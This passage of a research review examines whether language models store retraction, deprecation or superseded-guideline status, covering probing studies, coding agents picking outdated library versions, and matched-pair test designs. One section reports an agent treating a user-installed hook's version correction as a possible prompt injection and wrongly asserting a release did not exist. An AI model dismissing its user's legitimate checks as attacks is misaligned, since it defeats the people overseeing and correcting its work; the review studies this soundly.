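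Supplying relevant documentation reduced the number of working programs that used deprecated functions from seven to three when the model wrote from scratch, but the number went from 18 to 19 when it adapted existing code. Fine-tuning parts of the model for particular library versions raised the number of working adaptations from 53 to 66, but 25 of those used deprecated functions. The model got better at writing code that ran, but not much better at avoiding deprecated functions. Wu and colleagues did not run this comparison on larger models, and *LibEvoBench* does not report deprecated use separately, so neither shows how often the leading models of 2026 use deprecated functions.

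### Coding agents that can look things up

Models now often work as coding agents, which edit files, run commands and search for information by themselves. In *YUL*, Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026) tested two of them on 60 programming tasks that did not specify libraries, and recorded whether each agent chose the latest release of each task's main library or tool. Claude Opus 5.5, running in Claude Code, declared an older version in 42 of 146 runs (29%), and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, running in OpenCode, did so in 54 of 139 (39%).

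An older version is not necessarily deprecated, and the agents chose some older versions deliberately. For instance, both usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on an old version of Java. The test still shows where the agents got their information. Most of the outdated choices came from GitHub Actions, a service for automating software tasks, where both agents typed version numbers from memory and were out of date in all 30 of their runs. Neither agent was ever out of date with the standard tools for Python and JavaScript packages, which look up the latest release automatically.

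The agents had to decide whether to check Java package versions. Opus looked up versions in the official registry in 24 of 30 runs and declared an outdated version in 6. DeepSeek looked them up in only 14 runs and declared an outdated version in 19. An agent can therefore follow an official change it hasn't stored, if it checks. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model has little reason to check when the familiar function still runs.

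Sharma and colleagues then added a program that blocked outdated versions and gave the agent a message naming the release to use instead. This corrected 39 of Opus's 42 outdated runs and 52 of DeepSeek's 54. But in 9 of 30 GitHub Actions runs, DeepSeek treated the message as a possible prompt injection, which is text an attacker plants to manipulate a model. In one run, its reasoning included the claim that "v7 doesn't exist", although version 7 had come out after its training.

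Opus raised no such suspicions. Claude Code labels these messages as coming from a hook, a program the user installed, and instructs the model to treat them as the user's own. OpenCode passed on the same text as an error message without naming its source. Because a status depends on who assigns it, doubting an anonymous notice is reasonable. In some runs, DeepSeek accepted the new version after checking it against GitHub's official records.

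## Probing for the strength of clinical evidence

A linear probe of a model's hidden states might show whether the model has stored a retraction, which its answers alone cannot show. A search found no published probes of retracted, overruled or deprecated status.

The closest large experiment is Tayebi Arasteh's study of evidence grades, which medical panels assign to show how well research supports a recommendation. Like a retraction, a grade comes from a recognised body that can later change it. A grade also differs from truth, because a recommendation can turn out to be right or wrong whatever its grade.

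### Who graded the claims

Tayebi Arasteh collected 45,134 clinical claims from six public sources. Four of the sources supplied grades for a total of 20,611 claims, and Tayebi Arasteh converted these grades to a common scale of high, moderate, low and very low.

| Source | Graded claims | Origin of the grade | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trialstreamer, an automated database of clinical trials | 19,870 | Bands of a computed score for each trial's risk of bias | 22 words |
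| Medical reversals, practices that a later trial overturned | 395 | Apparent grade before the reversal, "high" by default | 130 words |
| Community Preventive Services Task Force (CPSTF), on public health programmes | 224 | The panel's finding | 15 words |
| US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF), on screening and prevention | 122 | The panel's letter grade | 9 words |

Only the two task forces' grades are institutional statuses, and they cover 346 claims, or 1.7% of the graded set. Trialstreamer's grades come from software scores, not a panel's judgment. The conversion rated the top-scoring quarter of trials moderate, the middle half low and the bottom quarter very low. Even a probe that predicted all the labels perfectly would therefore mostly be predicting a trial's rank in Trialstreamer's database.

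The conversion also treated the two panels differently. A CPSTF finding against a programme counted as high if it rested on strong evidence. A USPSTF grade of D, a recommendation against a service made with at least moderate certainty, counted as very low, as did a grade of I, for insufficient evidence. As a result, 19 services that the panel recommended against carry the same label as 49 that it could not judge.

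### From hidden state to grade

Tayebi Arasteh ran the claims through 22 open-weight models and, at every layer, recorded the hidden state of each claim's final token, which can reflect the whole claim. The models had from 0.6 billion to 70 billion weights and included general models, medical models and models trained to reason at length.

A linear probe then turned each hidden state into four probabilities, one per grade. Tayebi Arasteh fitted the probe on 14,425 claims, used another 3,093 to choose the best layer for each model, and scored it on a further 3,093. To put claims in order, the study combined the four probabilities into an expected grade:

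s(**h**) = Σₖ rₖ pₖ(**h**)

Here **h** is the hidden state, pₖ(**h**) is the probability of grade k, and rₖ is the rank of that grade, from 1 to 4. Suppose very low has rank 1 and high has rank 4. If the probe gives a claim probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, from very low to high, the expected grade is 0.1 + 1.0 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.4, a little above low.

The probes recovered some information about the grade from every model. Their AUROC, averaged over the four grades, had a median of 71.8% and ranged from 69.5% to 75.7%. Probes fitted to shuffled labels had a median of 44.8%.

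Tayebi Arasteh also asked the models to state each claim's grade. Sixteen gave usable answers without examples, with a median accuracy of 22%, compared with 47% for the probes. Giving the models eight worked examples did not help. Tayebi Arasteh concludes that the models carry a signal of evidence strength that does not show in their answers.

The difference in accuracy exaggerates this gap. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 were graded "low", so always answering "low" would score 48.5%, slightly more than the typical probe. Unlike the models, the probes could learn from the training labels that "low" was common. The question also didn't specify that "moderate" meant the best quarter of a database.

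Rank correlation is a fairer comparison because it depends on the order of the claims, not on how often each label occurs. The correlation with the true grade was 0.34 for the probes, −0.03 for the grades the models stated, and 0.08 for the grades they stated after seeing examples. The probes therefore ordered the claims a little better than chance, and the models' answers barely did.

### Word counts do better than hidden states

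A probe's score means little without a simpler baseline on the same task. Tayebi Arasteh fitted a lexical baseline that used only the words and word fragments in each claim, giving more weight to those that were rare in the collection. Its AUROC was 78.9%, higher than the probe's on any of the 22 models.

Adding the hidden states to the word-count baseline did not improve it for any model. On average, the combined classifier scored 5.6 points lower than the baseline alone. After Tayebi Arasteh controlled for the baseline's prediction, the correlation between the probe's score and the true grade fell to 0.11 and was not statistically significant in any model.

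This counts against a general representation of grade, because such a representation should contain information that a claim's wording does not. Among the USPSTF claims, "Screening for syphilis infection during pregnancy" has the panel's top grade, A, and "Screening for genital herpes infection" has a D. Neither phrase reveals its grade, but a model that had learned the medical literature could tell them apart, and its hidden states would then add information about the grade beyond the word counts.

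However, the labels made this hard to detect. Trialstreamer's software estimates the risk of bias from the text of trial reports, so it isn't surprising that another program can predict those estimates from similar text. A model that assessed the evidence better might score lower because its predictions differed from the software's estimates.

The fall of 5.6 points also suggests that the classifier with both kinds of information overfitted, picking up accidental patterns in the training set from the thousands of extra numbers it had per claim. It could have matched the baseline by ignoring the hidden states. The drop was only 2.0 points for the smallest model, Qwen3 0.6B, which has short hidden-state vectors, and 7.2 points for Qwen3 14B, whose vectors are longer. Overfitting may also help explain why the smallest model had the best probe, although the pattern did not continue in the largest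 models. Tayebi Arasteh's own explanation is that small models stay closer to surface word patterns, which a linear probe can read easily.

The probes beat a classifier based on a claim's length, its hedging words and the rarity of its vocabulary by 11.3 points, so they picked up more than these simple features. Within a single source, their median AUROC was still 59.9%, so their performance didn't depend only on identifying where a claim came from.

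A similar problem arose in law. In *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?*, Zhang and Ashley (2026) probed three small models for 26 fact patterns that matter in trade-secret cases, such as whether the plaintiff had taken security measures. The probes' AUROCs were between 99.8% and 100%, but a classifier that used only words and word pairs was also nearly perfect. Zhang and Ashley recommend using passages that change the legal facts but not the wording, for example by having someone other than the plaintiff take the same security measures.

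### Transfer to an unseen grading framework

If the hidden states encoded strength of support in general, a probe trained on some panels' grades should also predict another panel's grades. Tayebi Arasteh tested this by training the probe on two of the three grading frameworks (USPSTF, CPSTF and Trialstreamer) and evaluating it on the third. The median AUROC fell from 71.8% to 52.0%, no better than with shuffled labels.

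When whole medical topics were held out, the median score was 58.0%, and individual topics ranged from 38.7% for excessive alcohol use to 100% for cardiovascular disease. Tayebi Arasteh attributes the high scores to claims within a topic coming from a single source with its own pattern of grades, so the probe could score well by recognising the source.

The failure to transfer suggests that the probes had learned cues particular to each source. It is weaker evidence that the models lack any general signal, because a probe that had found one could also have failed to transfer between these frameworks. "Low" meant insufficient evidence in the CPSTF's findings but the middle half of the trials in Trialstreamer. Trialstreamer had no "high" claims, and the CPSTF had no "very low" ones. Holding out Trialstreamer also left only 346 claims for training.

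A researcher could apply the same test to institutional status by training a probe on retracted papers and testing it on overruled cases or deprecated functions, which share very little vocabulary with those papers. Success would be much stronger evidence for a general representation than a high score on other retracted papers.

### Steering along the grade direction

To test whether the models used this information, Tayebi Arasteh steered six of them, adding the grade direction to the hidden state as they generated text:

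**h**′ = **h** + α · h̄ · **w**

The vector **w** has length 1 and points toward higher grades, h̄ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer, and α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the models relied on this direction, increasing α should have steadily changed the certainty expressed in their answers. But pushing in this direction had no more consistent an effect than pushing in a random one. The slope was greater for the grade direction in three models and for the random direction in the other three.

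This is evidence against models having a representation of grade that drives what they say, but Tayebi Arasteh draws no causal conclusion from it. The test measured stated certainty, which could stay constant even if the model's assessment of the evidence changed. The choice of direction is also a problem, because the best direction for reading a property may not be the one along which the model varies it.

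Suppose one number in the hidden state is *g* + *n*, where *g* is the grade and *n* is unrelated noise, and a second number is *n*/10. The best probe subtracts ten times the second number from the first, leaving *g*, so its weights are (1, −10). But changing the grade changes only the first number, which moves the hidden state along (1, 0), 84° from the probe's weights. Steering along those weights would mostly change the second number, which contains only noise.

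This happens in real models too. *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (2026) studied models that infer rules from examples and found that the directions for reading a property were nearly perpendicular to those along which it varied, with cosines of 0.03 to 0.06. Steering along the probe directions had no effect. Steering along the other directions did not meet the researchers' preset standard either, so choosing a better direction may not be enough.

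### Is the grade separate from truth?

Tayebi Arasteh reports that the models represent evidence grade and truth separately. The two are strongly associated in the full collection, so Tayebi Arasteh built a balanced set in which half the claims at each grade were true and half were false. In this set, the directions for grade and truth were 90.0° apart, and the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 50.4%, about chance. If this result held, it would matter for the study of retraction, which is hard because retraction and truth are also strongly associated.

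The angle is weak evidence, because almost any two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Even a direction fitted to pure noise would pass this test. The cosine of the angle between two random directions in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*. For a model whose hidden states have 4,096 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.016, so 95% of random pairs are within 1.8° of a right angle.

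The angle reveals little, even in Tayebi Arasteh's own results. In the unbalanced collection, the grade direction predicted truth with an AUROC of 84.2%, although it was at 89.3° to the truth direction. The study also calculated the two directions differently. It took the grade direction from regression weights, like the (1, −10) above, and the truth direction from the difference between the average hidden states of true and false claims, like the (1, 0). Even two directions for the same property could be almost perpendicular if they were calculated in these two ways.

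The 50.4% does not depend on angles, but it could be explained by the different sources of the claims rather than their grades. Only two grades, low and high, had enough claims for the balanced set. The low-grade claims came almost entirely from Evidence Inference, a collection of trial results. A typical true claim there is "Vitamin A significantly increases serum iron compared with placebo", and the false version replaces "increases" with "decreases". Evidence Inference has no grades, so Tayebi Arasteh assigned "low" to every significant result. The true high-grade claims were panel recommendations, and the false ones were medical reversals.

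A reader could tell these two groups of claims apart without knowing anything about evidence. The probe separated them with an AUROC of 99.9%, probably because it had learned to recognise the source. Half the claims in each group were true, so recognising the group would predict truth no better than guessing. The experiment therefore shows that a signal of source is separate from truth, which is uncontroversial.

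None of the sources could have supplied a better test. Grade determines the truth label in the USPSTF claims, because Tayebi Arasteh counted A, B and C recommendations as true and D recommendations as false. The CPSTF contributed only two false claims, and Trialstreamer's claims had no truth labels. A proper test needs claims from one source, in one style, that vary in grade while their truth label stays the same.

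### Medical reversals and the knowledge cutoff

The 395 medical reversals are the claims most like superseded guidelines. Herrera-Perez and colleagues published the list in 2019 after reviewing trials in three medical journals. Each reversal is a practice that doctors had adopted before a randomised trial found that it did not work or did harm. Panels often revise their guidelines after such a trial, but the trial itself is not an institutional decision to withdraw a recommendation.

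Tayebi Arasteh used the reversals as examples of false claims that once had strong support, but their wording makes them unsuitable for this. One passage describes a trial of locked boxes for storing pesticides in rural Sri Lanka, reports that the boxes did not reduce poisonings, and ends, "This is a reversal of lockable storage containers to reduce self-poisoning." The study labelled it as false and highly graded, though the passage accurately reports the trial and states that the practice was reversed. The reversals are also several times longer than the other claims, so a probe could recognise them by length.

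The paper's methods section describes a promising further test of whether the probe's output matches a practice's grade from before or after its reversal, depending on each model's knowledge cutoff. The paper reports no result for this test, and the supplement gives only the earlier grade for all 395 reversals. The comparison was not possible with these 22 models anyway, because they all came out in 2023 or later and have knowledge cutoffs after every reversal on the 2019 list.

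The test would be valuable with more recent reversals, because an older and a newer model would be given exactly the same text, and only the newer one could have been trained on information about the change. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, collected 317 dated changes in medical advice, law, software and the policies of online platforms that would suit this test. The twelve models they tested answered 88% to 100% of questions about long-settled medical reversals correctly, but only 61% to 90% of those about recent ones. Some of this gap may come from difficulty, since the questions differed.

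Ahmed and colleagues also fitted a probe that comes closer to testing for superseded status. It used the hidden state just before a model began to answer to predict whether the model would give the current answer or the superseded one. The table compares the probe's AUROC with a lexical baseline's.

| Model and field | Questions | Probe | Lexical baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, medicine | 75 | 63.1% | 41.1% |
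| Llama 3.1 8B, medicine | 81 | 67.4% | 54.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, software | 17 | 71.4% | 57.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, platform policy | 12 | 85.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, law | 36 | 31.6% | 46.1% |

The probe beat the baseline in four of the five comparisons, which Tayebi Arasteh's probes never did. But the samples are tiny, and several scores are well below 50%, which suggests a lot of noise. The probe also predicted the model's own answer, not the status of any claim. It could have succeeded by detecting unfamiliar questions. Ahmed and colleagues do not claim that the model recognised which answer was current.

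Dates, like wording, can inflate a probe's score. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) describes probes that predicted whether a fact had changed, with AUROCs of 94% to 98% across six models. The year in the question partly predicted the answer, because more facts had changed in later years. When the researchers used only years after each model's cutoff, the scores fell to between 80% and 93%. They also kept all questions about the same fact on one side of the train-test split, so that the probe could not rely on memorising which facts had changed.

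### What a retraction probe might read instead

A probe trained to distinguish retracted from unretracted papers would probably score well even on a model that had never learned of any retraction, because many retracted papers come from paper mills, businesses that sell fake manuscripts, and these manuscripts have a recognisable style. Bless, Waldis and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Evolution of Scientific Misconduct*, found that retracted papers repeat words more and use distinctive phrases. Their best text classifiers identified paper-mill articles and automatically generated text with F1 scores above 0.9.

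Mohasel Arjomandi counted 13,210 papers in the Retraction Watch database with a first retraction notice in 2023, the most of any year. Journals retracted 6,782 papers that year for reasons connected with paper mills, up from 246 in 2020. About half of a random sample of papers retracted in 2023 would therefore come from paper mills, and a probe could score well by recognising their prose.

Other retracted papers are harder to spot. Chen, Ayoobi and colleagues (2025), in *Pub-Guard-LLM*, assembled 12,192 biomedical articles, about a quarter of them retracted, and trained classifiers on titles, abstracts and details of the authors, institutions and journals. On the general test set, five ordinary classifiers had F1 scores of 0.58 to 0.61, and the researchers' own system reached 0.69. Labelling every article as retracted would score 0.37.

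The best of the five was SciBERT, a small model from 2019, which cannot have learned of the many retractions since then. Its score must come largely from features that retracted papers share. Some of these may have been in the author and journal details, so the result does not show how well the wording alone predicts retraction. Chen and colleagues intend their system to warn editors before peer review, when a paper has not yet been retracted, so a classifier used this way cannot rely on retraction status.

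Leaving out paper-mill articles would solve only part of the problem. Mohasel Arjomandi notes that retractions come in batches within particular journals and special issues. A probe might learn the topics of a few special issues and then recognise other papers from them in the test set. A researcher could prevent this by putting each journal entirely in either the training set or the test set, and by choosing unretracted papers from the same issues as the retracted ones.

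Models may also store little information about retraction status. Thelwall tested three models on some of the most famous retractions in science, and they denied more than 80% of them. If the models had not stored even these, a probe that seemed to detect obscure retractions would almost certainly be detecting something else.

### Matched pairs

The surest way to keep a probe from relying on style is to give it pairs of texts with the same wording but different status. Tayebi Arasteh looked among the clinical claims for nearly identical ones with different grades but found almost none. Researchers who want matched pairs will usually have to write them. In every group of less similar pairs, word counts put the claims in the right order more often than the hidden states did.

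For status that a document supplies, this is easy. Consider two invented papers, each with a finding that other laboratories have confirmed:

- *Version 1:* The journal retracted the Alder paper and corrected the Birch paper.
- *Version 2:* The journal retracted the Birch paper and corrected the Alder paper.

Each version then ends with "the Alder paper", and the probe reads the hidden state at the last token. The Alder paper is retracted in one version and only corrected in the other. Both versions contain the same words, so a classifier that only counts words must give them the same score, and its AUROC is 50%. The paper's finding is confirmed in both, so a probe for truth shouldn't separate them either.

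Some shortcuts remain. The retracted paper is always named first, so half the pairs should reverse the order of the two clauses. The two versions contain the same word pairs, but a classifier that uses three-word phrases could learn from "retracted the Alder", so the test pairs should use names that did not appear in training. Even then, success would show only that the model had extracted the status from the text and linked it to the right paper.

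Testing stored status is harder because the prompt cannot mention it. The table lists comparisons that would each remove a different rival explanation.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| One paper's abstract, given to versions of a model with cutoffs before and after the retraction | Every word of the text | Style and topic |
| Retracted and valid papers by the same author, from the same journals and years | Author, field and much of the style | The author's reputation |
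| Papers retracted for ethics violations, and valid papers with equally well-confirmed findings | Truth, as far as anyone knows | A probe for truth |
| One function call, with the library version just before or just after its deprecation | All the code except the version number | The style of old code |

No single row is sufficient. Two versions of a model differ in more than their knowledge of one retraction, so the first comparison should also include papers that stayed in good standing. If the probe's score rose between versions for the retracted papers but not for the others, the change in status would be the most likely cause. The second row could start with the Boldt papers that Metze's team has already given to chatbots.

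Ahmed and colleagues have already used pairs like these to study a related question. They took 50 pieces of official advice and changed only the date of the user's question, so that the same text was valid in one version and superseded in the other. The models seldom changed their answers based on the dates alone. When the prompt also included the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen2.5 72B switched to the current answer in all 50 cases and Llama 3.1 70B in 47.

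They then copied the hidden states at the date from one version into the other. This carried over almost the entire effect of the date, while copying the states at the document's own date, which was the same in both versions, had almost no effect. The experiment used only 20 items per model, chosen because they showed the effect. It is still better evidence that the models use this information than any of the steering tests, including Ahmed and colleagues' own, in which a learned direction did no better than random ones. The components involved also helped the models compare ordinary dates and numbers, so they are not specific to status.

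Even carefully matched groups can differ in ways the matching missed. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that an answer cites a replaced internet standard. For comparison, they included standards that a newer document had updated without replacing, and matched the two groups on title, date and topic. After the runs, they found that a replacement usually repeats most of the old document's abstract, with a median similarity of 0.80 for documents with near-identical titles, while an update does not (0.17). A model could have used this overlap instead of working out which document was still in force. Testing a lexical baseline on the pairs before running the models would expose many such flaws.

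A probe's failure on matched pairs would not prove that status is absent, either. Dokme and Heck (2026), in *Lost with a Map*, studied conversations in which a user gives a detail of a booking and may later change it. The two versions in each matched pair contained the same two values and differed only in a final cue that settled which one was current. Probes of eight models picked the current value only 51% to 59% of the time, against 50% for guessing, and nonlinear probes did no better on the four models tested. Yet Llama 70B itself chose correctly in both versions of 72% of the pairs. The model must have had the information in some form that the probes could not detect at the position they read.

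In *When Context Changes* (2026), a probe read the current value from the final layer even when the model then answered with an old one. On those errors, the probe gave the current value an average probability of 85% in Qwen and 82% in Llama, compared with 3% to 6% after the researchers shuffled the labels.

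## Probing for truth, changeability and order of learning

A probe for retraction could also succeed by detecting another property that the model computes. Retracted findings are more likely than others to be false, some kinds of fact go out of date faster than others, and a paper may appear early or late in a model's training. Researchers have found traces of all three properties (truth, changeability and order of learning) in hidden states. A model could use any of them to predict an item's status, and an experimenter could mistake them for status itself.

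### The average difference between true and false

The simplest way to find a truth direction is to subtract one average from another. Let **μ**₊ be the average hidden state of a set of true statements and **μ**₋ the average for a set of false ones. The difference-in-means direction is

**θ** = **μ**₊ − **μ**₋

The numbers in **θ** are the weights of a linear probe. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 1) for false ones. Then **θ** is (2, 0). A statement with the hidden state (2.5, 4) scores 2 × 2.5 + 0 × 4 = 5. This is above 4, the score of the midpoint between the two averages, so the probe classifies the statement as true.

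*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) contrasts probes of this kind with logistic regression. These probes rely on an assumption about how hidden states are arranged, while logistic regression only maximises the probability of the correct labels. Weights that classify well can still be a poor direction for steering. This may also be a problem in Tayebi Arasteh's tests.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) applied the method to Meta's Llama 2 models. They used simple statements about the locations of cities, the meanings of Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and read the hidden state at the closing punctuation mark. In the two larger models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified the statements about Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. The two topics have little in common, so this suggested a general signal of truth.

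They also checked that the probes were not just detecting plausible text. The model's most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. Among negated statements like this one, the false ones tended to be more probable, and probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance.

The direction also affected the models' answers. Marks and Tegmark computed it from statements about cities, then added it to the hidden states of false statements about Spanish words. In the 13-billion-parameter model, this moved the output 85% of the way from the usual answer for a false statement to the usual answer for a true one. A direction from logistic regression moved it only 33%.

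However, Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements, and they acknowledge that they could not distinguish truth from related properties such as "commonly believed". This distinction matters for retracted research, because people may keep believing and repeating a finding long after the journal has retracted the paper.

### Negation and context

Later work found that truth directions are less general than these results implied. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France." From layer 4 onwards, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia," probes from layers 4 to 10 got nearly every answer backwards, with an AUROC close to zero. These probes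 may have learned whether the city and the country belong together, which gives the right answer for "is in" and the wrong answer for "is not in." Probes from the middle layers worked on both forms.

The direction can also reverse during a conversation. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) describes replaying prewritten conversations, including one about consciousness, to a Gemma model. The model's representations of general facts stayed roughly the same, but they inverted for questions about the conversation's subject, so factual answers scored as non-factual.

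This complicates any test that puts a retraction notice in the prompt. If the notice lowered a finding's score on the truth direction, the model might only have adjusted to what the conversation treats as true, without representing that a journal withdrew the paper.

A truth direction could still help test for stored status if researchers applied it to sentences about status, such as the true statement "*Nature* has retracted the lutetium hydride paper." They could train a probe on statements about cities and numbers, then score sentences of this form for retracted papers and for equally famous papers in good standing. Because the probe would be trained on no retracted papers, it could not have learned the prose style of paper mills. The test should also include the negated sentences, given how the early-layer probes failed. Higher scores for the true sentences would suggest that the model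 had stored the retractions, but not that its hidden states represent the status when it reads the finding alone.

### Recall of stored knowledge

In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that hidden states mainly reflect whether a model is recalling stored knowledge, not whether its output is true. They had Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B complete 12,293 factual sentences. When a model was wrong, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the final token and measured how much the model's predictions changed.

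A large change meant that the error depended on what the model associates with the subject. For example, a model might complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" because Obama and Chicago often appear together in text. Cheang and colleagues call this kind of error an associated hallucination. A small change meant that the model had little knowledge of the subject and had produced a plausible guess, which they call an unassociated hallucination.

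They then tested how well several signals separated each kind of error from correct answers. The table gives the AUROCs for Llama.

| Signal | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Probe of the final token | 69% | 93% |
| Probe of the subject's name | 65% | 91% |
| Probe of attention to the subject | 58% | 92% |
| Probability of the answer | 49% | 86% |
| Popularity of the subject on Wikipedia | 48% | 87% |

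All five signals detected guesses well, but none reliably detected errors that came from a strong association. When Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline questions on which it had guessed, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind. When they trained it on questions where a strong association had caused the error, it declined only 33%.

Some trace of correctness remains, since 69% is well above chance. The cutoff between the two kinds of error is also somewhat arbitrary, because the researchers set it at the average change for correct answers. The experiment does not directly contradict the one with Llama 2, because Marks and Tegmark probed statements that they supplied, whereas Cheang and colleagues probed the models' own answers. Poulis and colleagues treat these as different problems.

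The result suggests that a widely repeated finding will look like an accepted fact even if it has been retracted. If 380 of 400 training documents state a finding without mentioning its retraction, the model will probably recall it as strongly as a sound result. Findings from obscure papers will look like weak knowledge, whether or not a journal has retracted them. A probe trained on Thelwall's two sets of papers, famous retracted ones and ordinary valid ones, could therefore score well by measuring strength of recall.

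### When a model takes back its own answer

Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, use "retraction" in a different sense, to mean a model's admission that the answer it has just given is wrong. They put questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" to three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. A model might answer "Hillary Clinton", yet reply correctly when asked separately where Clinton was born. Yang and Jia kept only wrong answers that the model contradicted in this way, then gave the model each question followed by its wrong answer and let it continue writing.

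The models rarely withdrew these answers, although they had the knowledge to do so. They withdrew between 1.5% and 25% of them, depending on the model and the type of question.

To find out why, Yang and Jia trained truth probes on three unrelated sets of questions and applied them to the model's hidden states just after each answer. The scores depended more on whether the model withdrew an answer than on whether the answer was correct. Wrong answers that the model did not withdraw scored high, like correct ones, and answers that it withdrew scored low, even when they were correct. Yang and Jia call the score a measure of the model's internal belief.

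They tested whether this belief affects behaviour by steering at the answer's last token, along the difference-in-means direction between correct and incorrect answers. Lowering belief made the models withdraw more than 70% of all their answers, and raising it made them withdraw almost none. But lowering belief did not make the models better at picking out wrong answers. On the questions about birthplaces and professions, Llama 3.1 8B went from withdrawing 26% of its wrong answers to 93%, but the share of withdrawn answers that were wrong fell from 90% to about half.

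Part of the effect came from whether the model kept writing after its answer. Without steering, Llama stopped right after the answer 74% of the time on these questions. Raising belief increased that rate to 99%. Lowering belief cut it to 0.2%, so the model went on to add details, such as a birthplace, that could expose the mistake. Steering also changed the information that later tokens drew from the answer. Copying only that information into an unsteered model raised the share of wrong answers it withdrew to 54%.

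The property Yang and Jia call belief may partly be the strength of recall that Cheang and colleagues describe. The wrong answer is strongly associated with Clinton because Clinton represented New York in the Senate. A probe that responded to such associations would give that answer a high score, even though the model can state Clinton's birthplace when asked.

A model withdrawing an answer has little in common with a journal retracting a paper. The model takes back its own words because its internal estimate of their truth is low, and this changes nothing outside the conversation. A journal withdraws other people's work, and the retraction stands even if readers think the finding is correct. We therefore can't infer how many journal retractions models have stored from the fact that they withdraw few of their wrong answers.

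A researcher could still use the belief direction to study status, by lowering a model's belief in a finding and then asking it whether the journal had retracted the paper. If the model became more likely to answer yes, its answers about status would depend at least partly on its estimate of truth. If its answers stayed the same while its belief in the finding changed, that would be evidence that it represents status separately from truth.

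### Facts that can change

A model might also distinguish facts that can change, such as who governs a country, from facts that cannot, such as where someone was born. *MULAN* (Fierro, Garneau and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 35 relations from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Thirteen can change over time, twelve are fixed and have one answer, and ten are fixed but have several answers, such as the countries that border Germany. The last group is a useful control because changeable facts also have several answers in the training text, such as the clubs a footballer has played for.

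The researchers tested six models from the LLaMA and Falcon families, each with 7 billion weights. They trained linear probes on the final hidden states of statements about some relations and tested them on statements about others. The probes correctly classified 74% to 89% of the new statements as changeable or fixed. A classifier given only the words of the sentence templates was right 64% of the time when the fixed facts had one answer and 60% when they had several. Differences in how often the subjects appear on Wikipedia did not explain the result either.

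A probe with enough weights could memorise which relations are changeable without finding any feature they share. To check for this, Fierro and colleagues made a set of control labels by randomly marking each relation as changeable or fixed. A probe can fit these labels only by recognising each relation and memorising its label. If the hidden states contain a general signal of changeability, the real labels should be much easier to learn than the control labels.

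They measured ease of learning by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the hidden states. The sender transmits the labels in blocks. After each block, sender and receiver train the same probe on everything sent so far, and its predictions shorten the message for the next block. With K possible labels and t₁ labels in the first block, the total length is

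L = t₁ log₂ K − Σⱼ log₂ p(yⱼ | **h**ⱼ)

The sum covers every label after the first block, and p(yⱼ | **h**ⱼ) is the probability that the latest probe gives to the correct label yⱼ. A label adds almost no bits to the sum if the probe confidently predicts it, but many if the probe is confident in a wrong label.

Suppose there are 1,000 statements and two possible labels. Sending the labels without a probe takes 1,000 bits. If the first block has 100 labels, they are sent without a probe and take 100 bits. If the probe then gives the correct label a probability of 90% for each of the other 900 statements, each label takes 0.152 bits, and all 900 take 137 bits. The total is 237 bits, so the compression is 1,000/237, or about 4.2, compared with 1 for a probe that learned nothing.

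When the fixed facts had one answer, compression was 8.0 to 12.7 with the real labels and 0.9 to 1.4 with random labels. This is good evidence that changeable relations share something in the hidden states. When the fixed facts had several answers, the contrast was less sharp, with 6.4 to 15.0 for the real labels and 1.4 to 7.5 for the random ones. Random labels reached 7.5, so recognising individual relations can sometimes be quite easy, but the real labels still compressed better in every model.

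These results do not show that models represent whether an answer has been replaced. For each question, the researchers picked one of the recorded answers at random, so a sentence naming a former president had the same label as one naming the current president. The probe therefore learned that presidencies change hands, but not which presidents have left office. Similarly, any published paper can be retracted and any court precedent can be overruled, so a signal of changeability would be equally strong whether or not a paper had been retracted or a precedent overruled.

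Whether a fact is changeable might affect how readily a model updates its answer. Fierro and colleagues also told six models to imagine that a fact had a new answer and then asked about it. In four of them, the new answer replaced the old one more often for changeable facts than for either kind of fixed fact. Llama 2 Chat, for example, adopted 53% of the new answers for changeable facts and about 40% for fixed ones. A research finding is usually written as a fixed fact. A model might therefore be less likely to update when told that a journal has withdrawn a finding than when told that a country has a new leader, but no one seems to have tested this.

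### Estimating whether an answer is out of date

The probes in *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* come closer to detecting status, because they predict whether a particular answer has changed. The questions are about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organisations and owners of companies. A fact counts as changed if the answer at the model's knowledge cutoff differs from the answer in April 2026.

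The models could not have learned of these changes unless their training text ran past the stated cutoffs. A probe that predicts the changes well must therefore be using signs that a change was likely, such as how long someone had already held a post, rather than a record that it happened.

The researchers compared the probe with a formula that estimates the same risk from each post's history alone:

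s = 1 − exp(−ρt)

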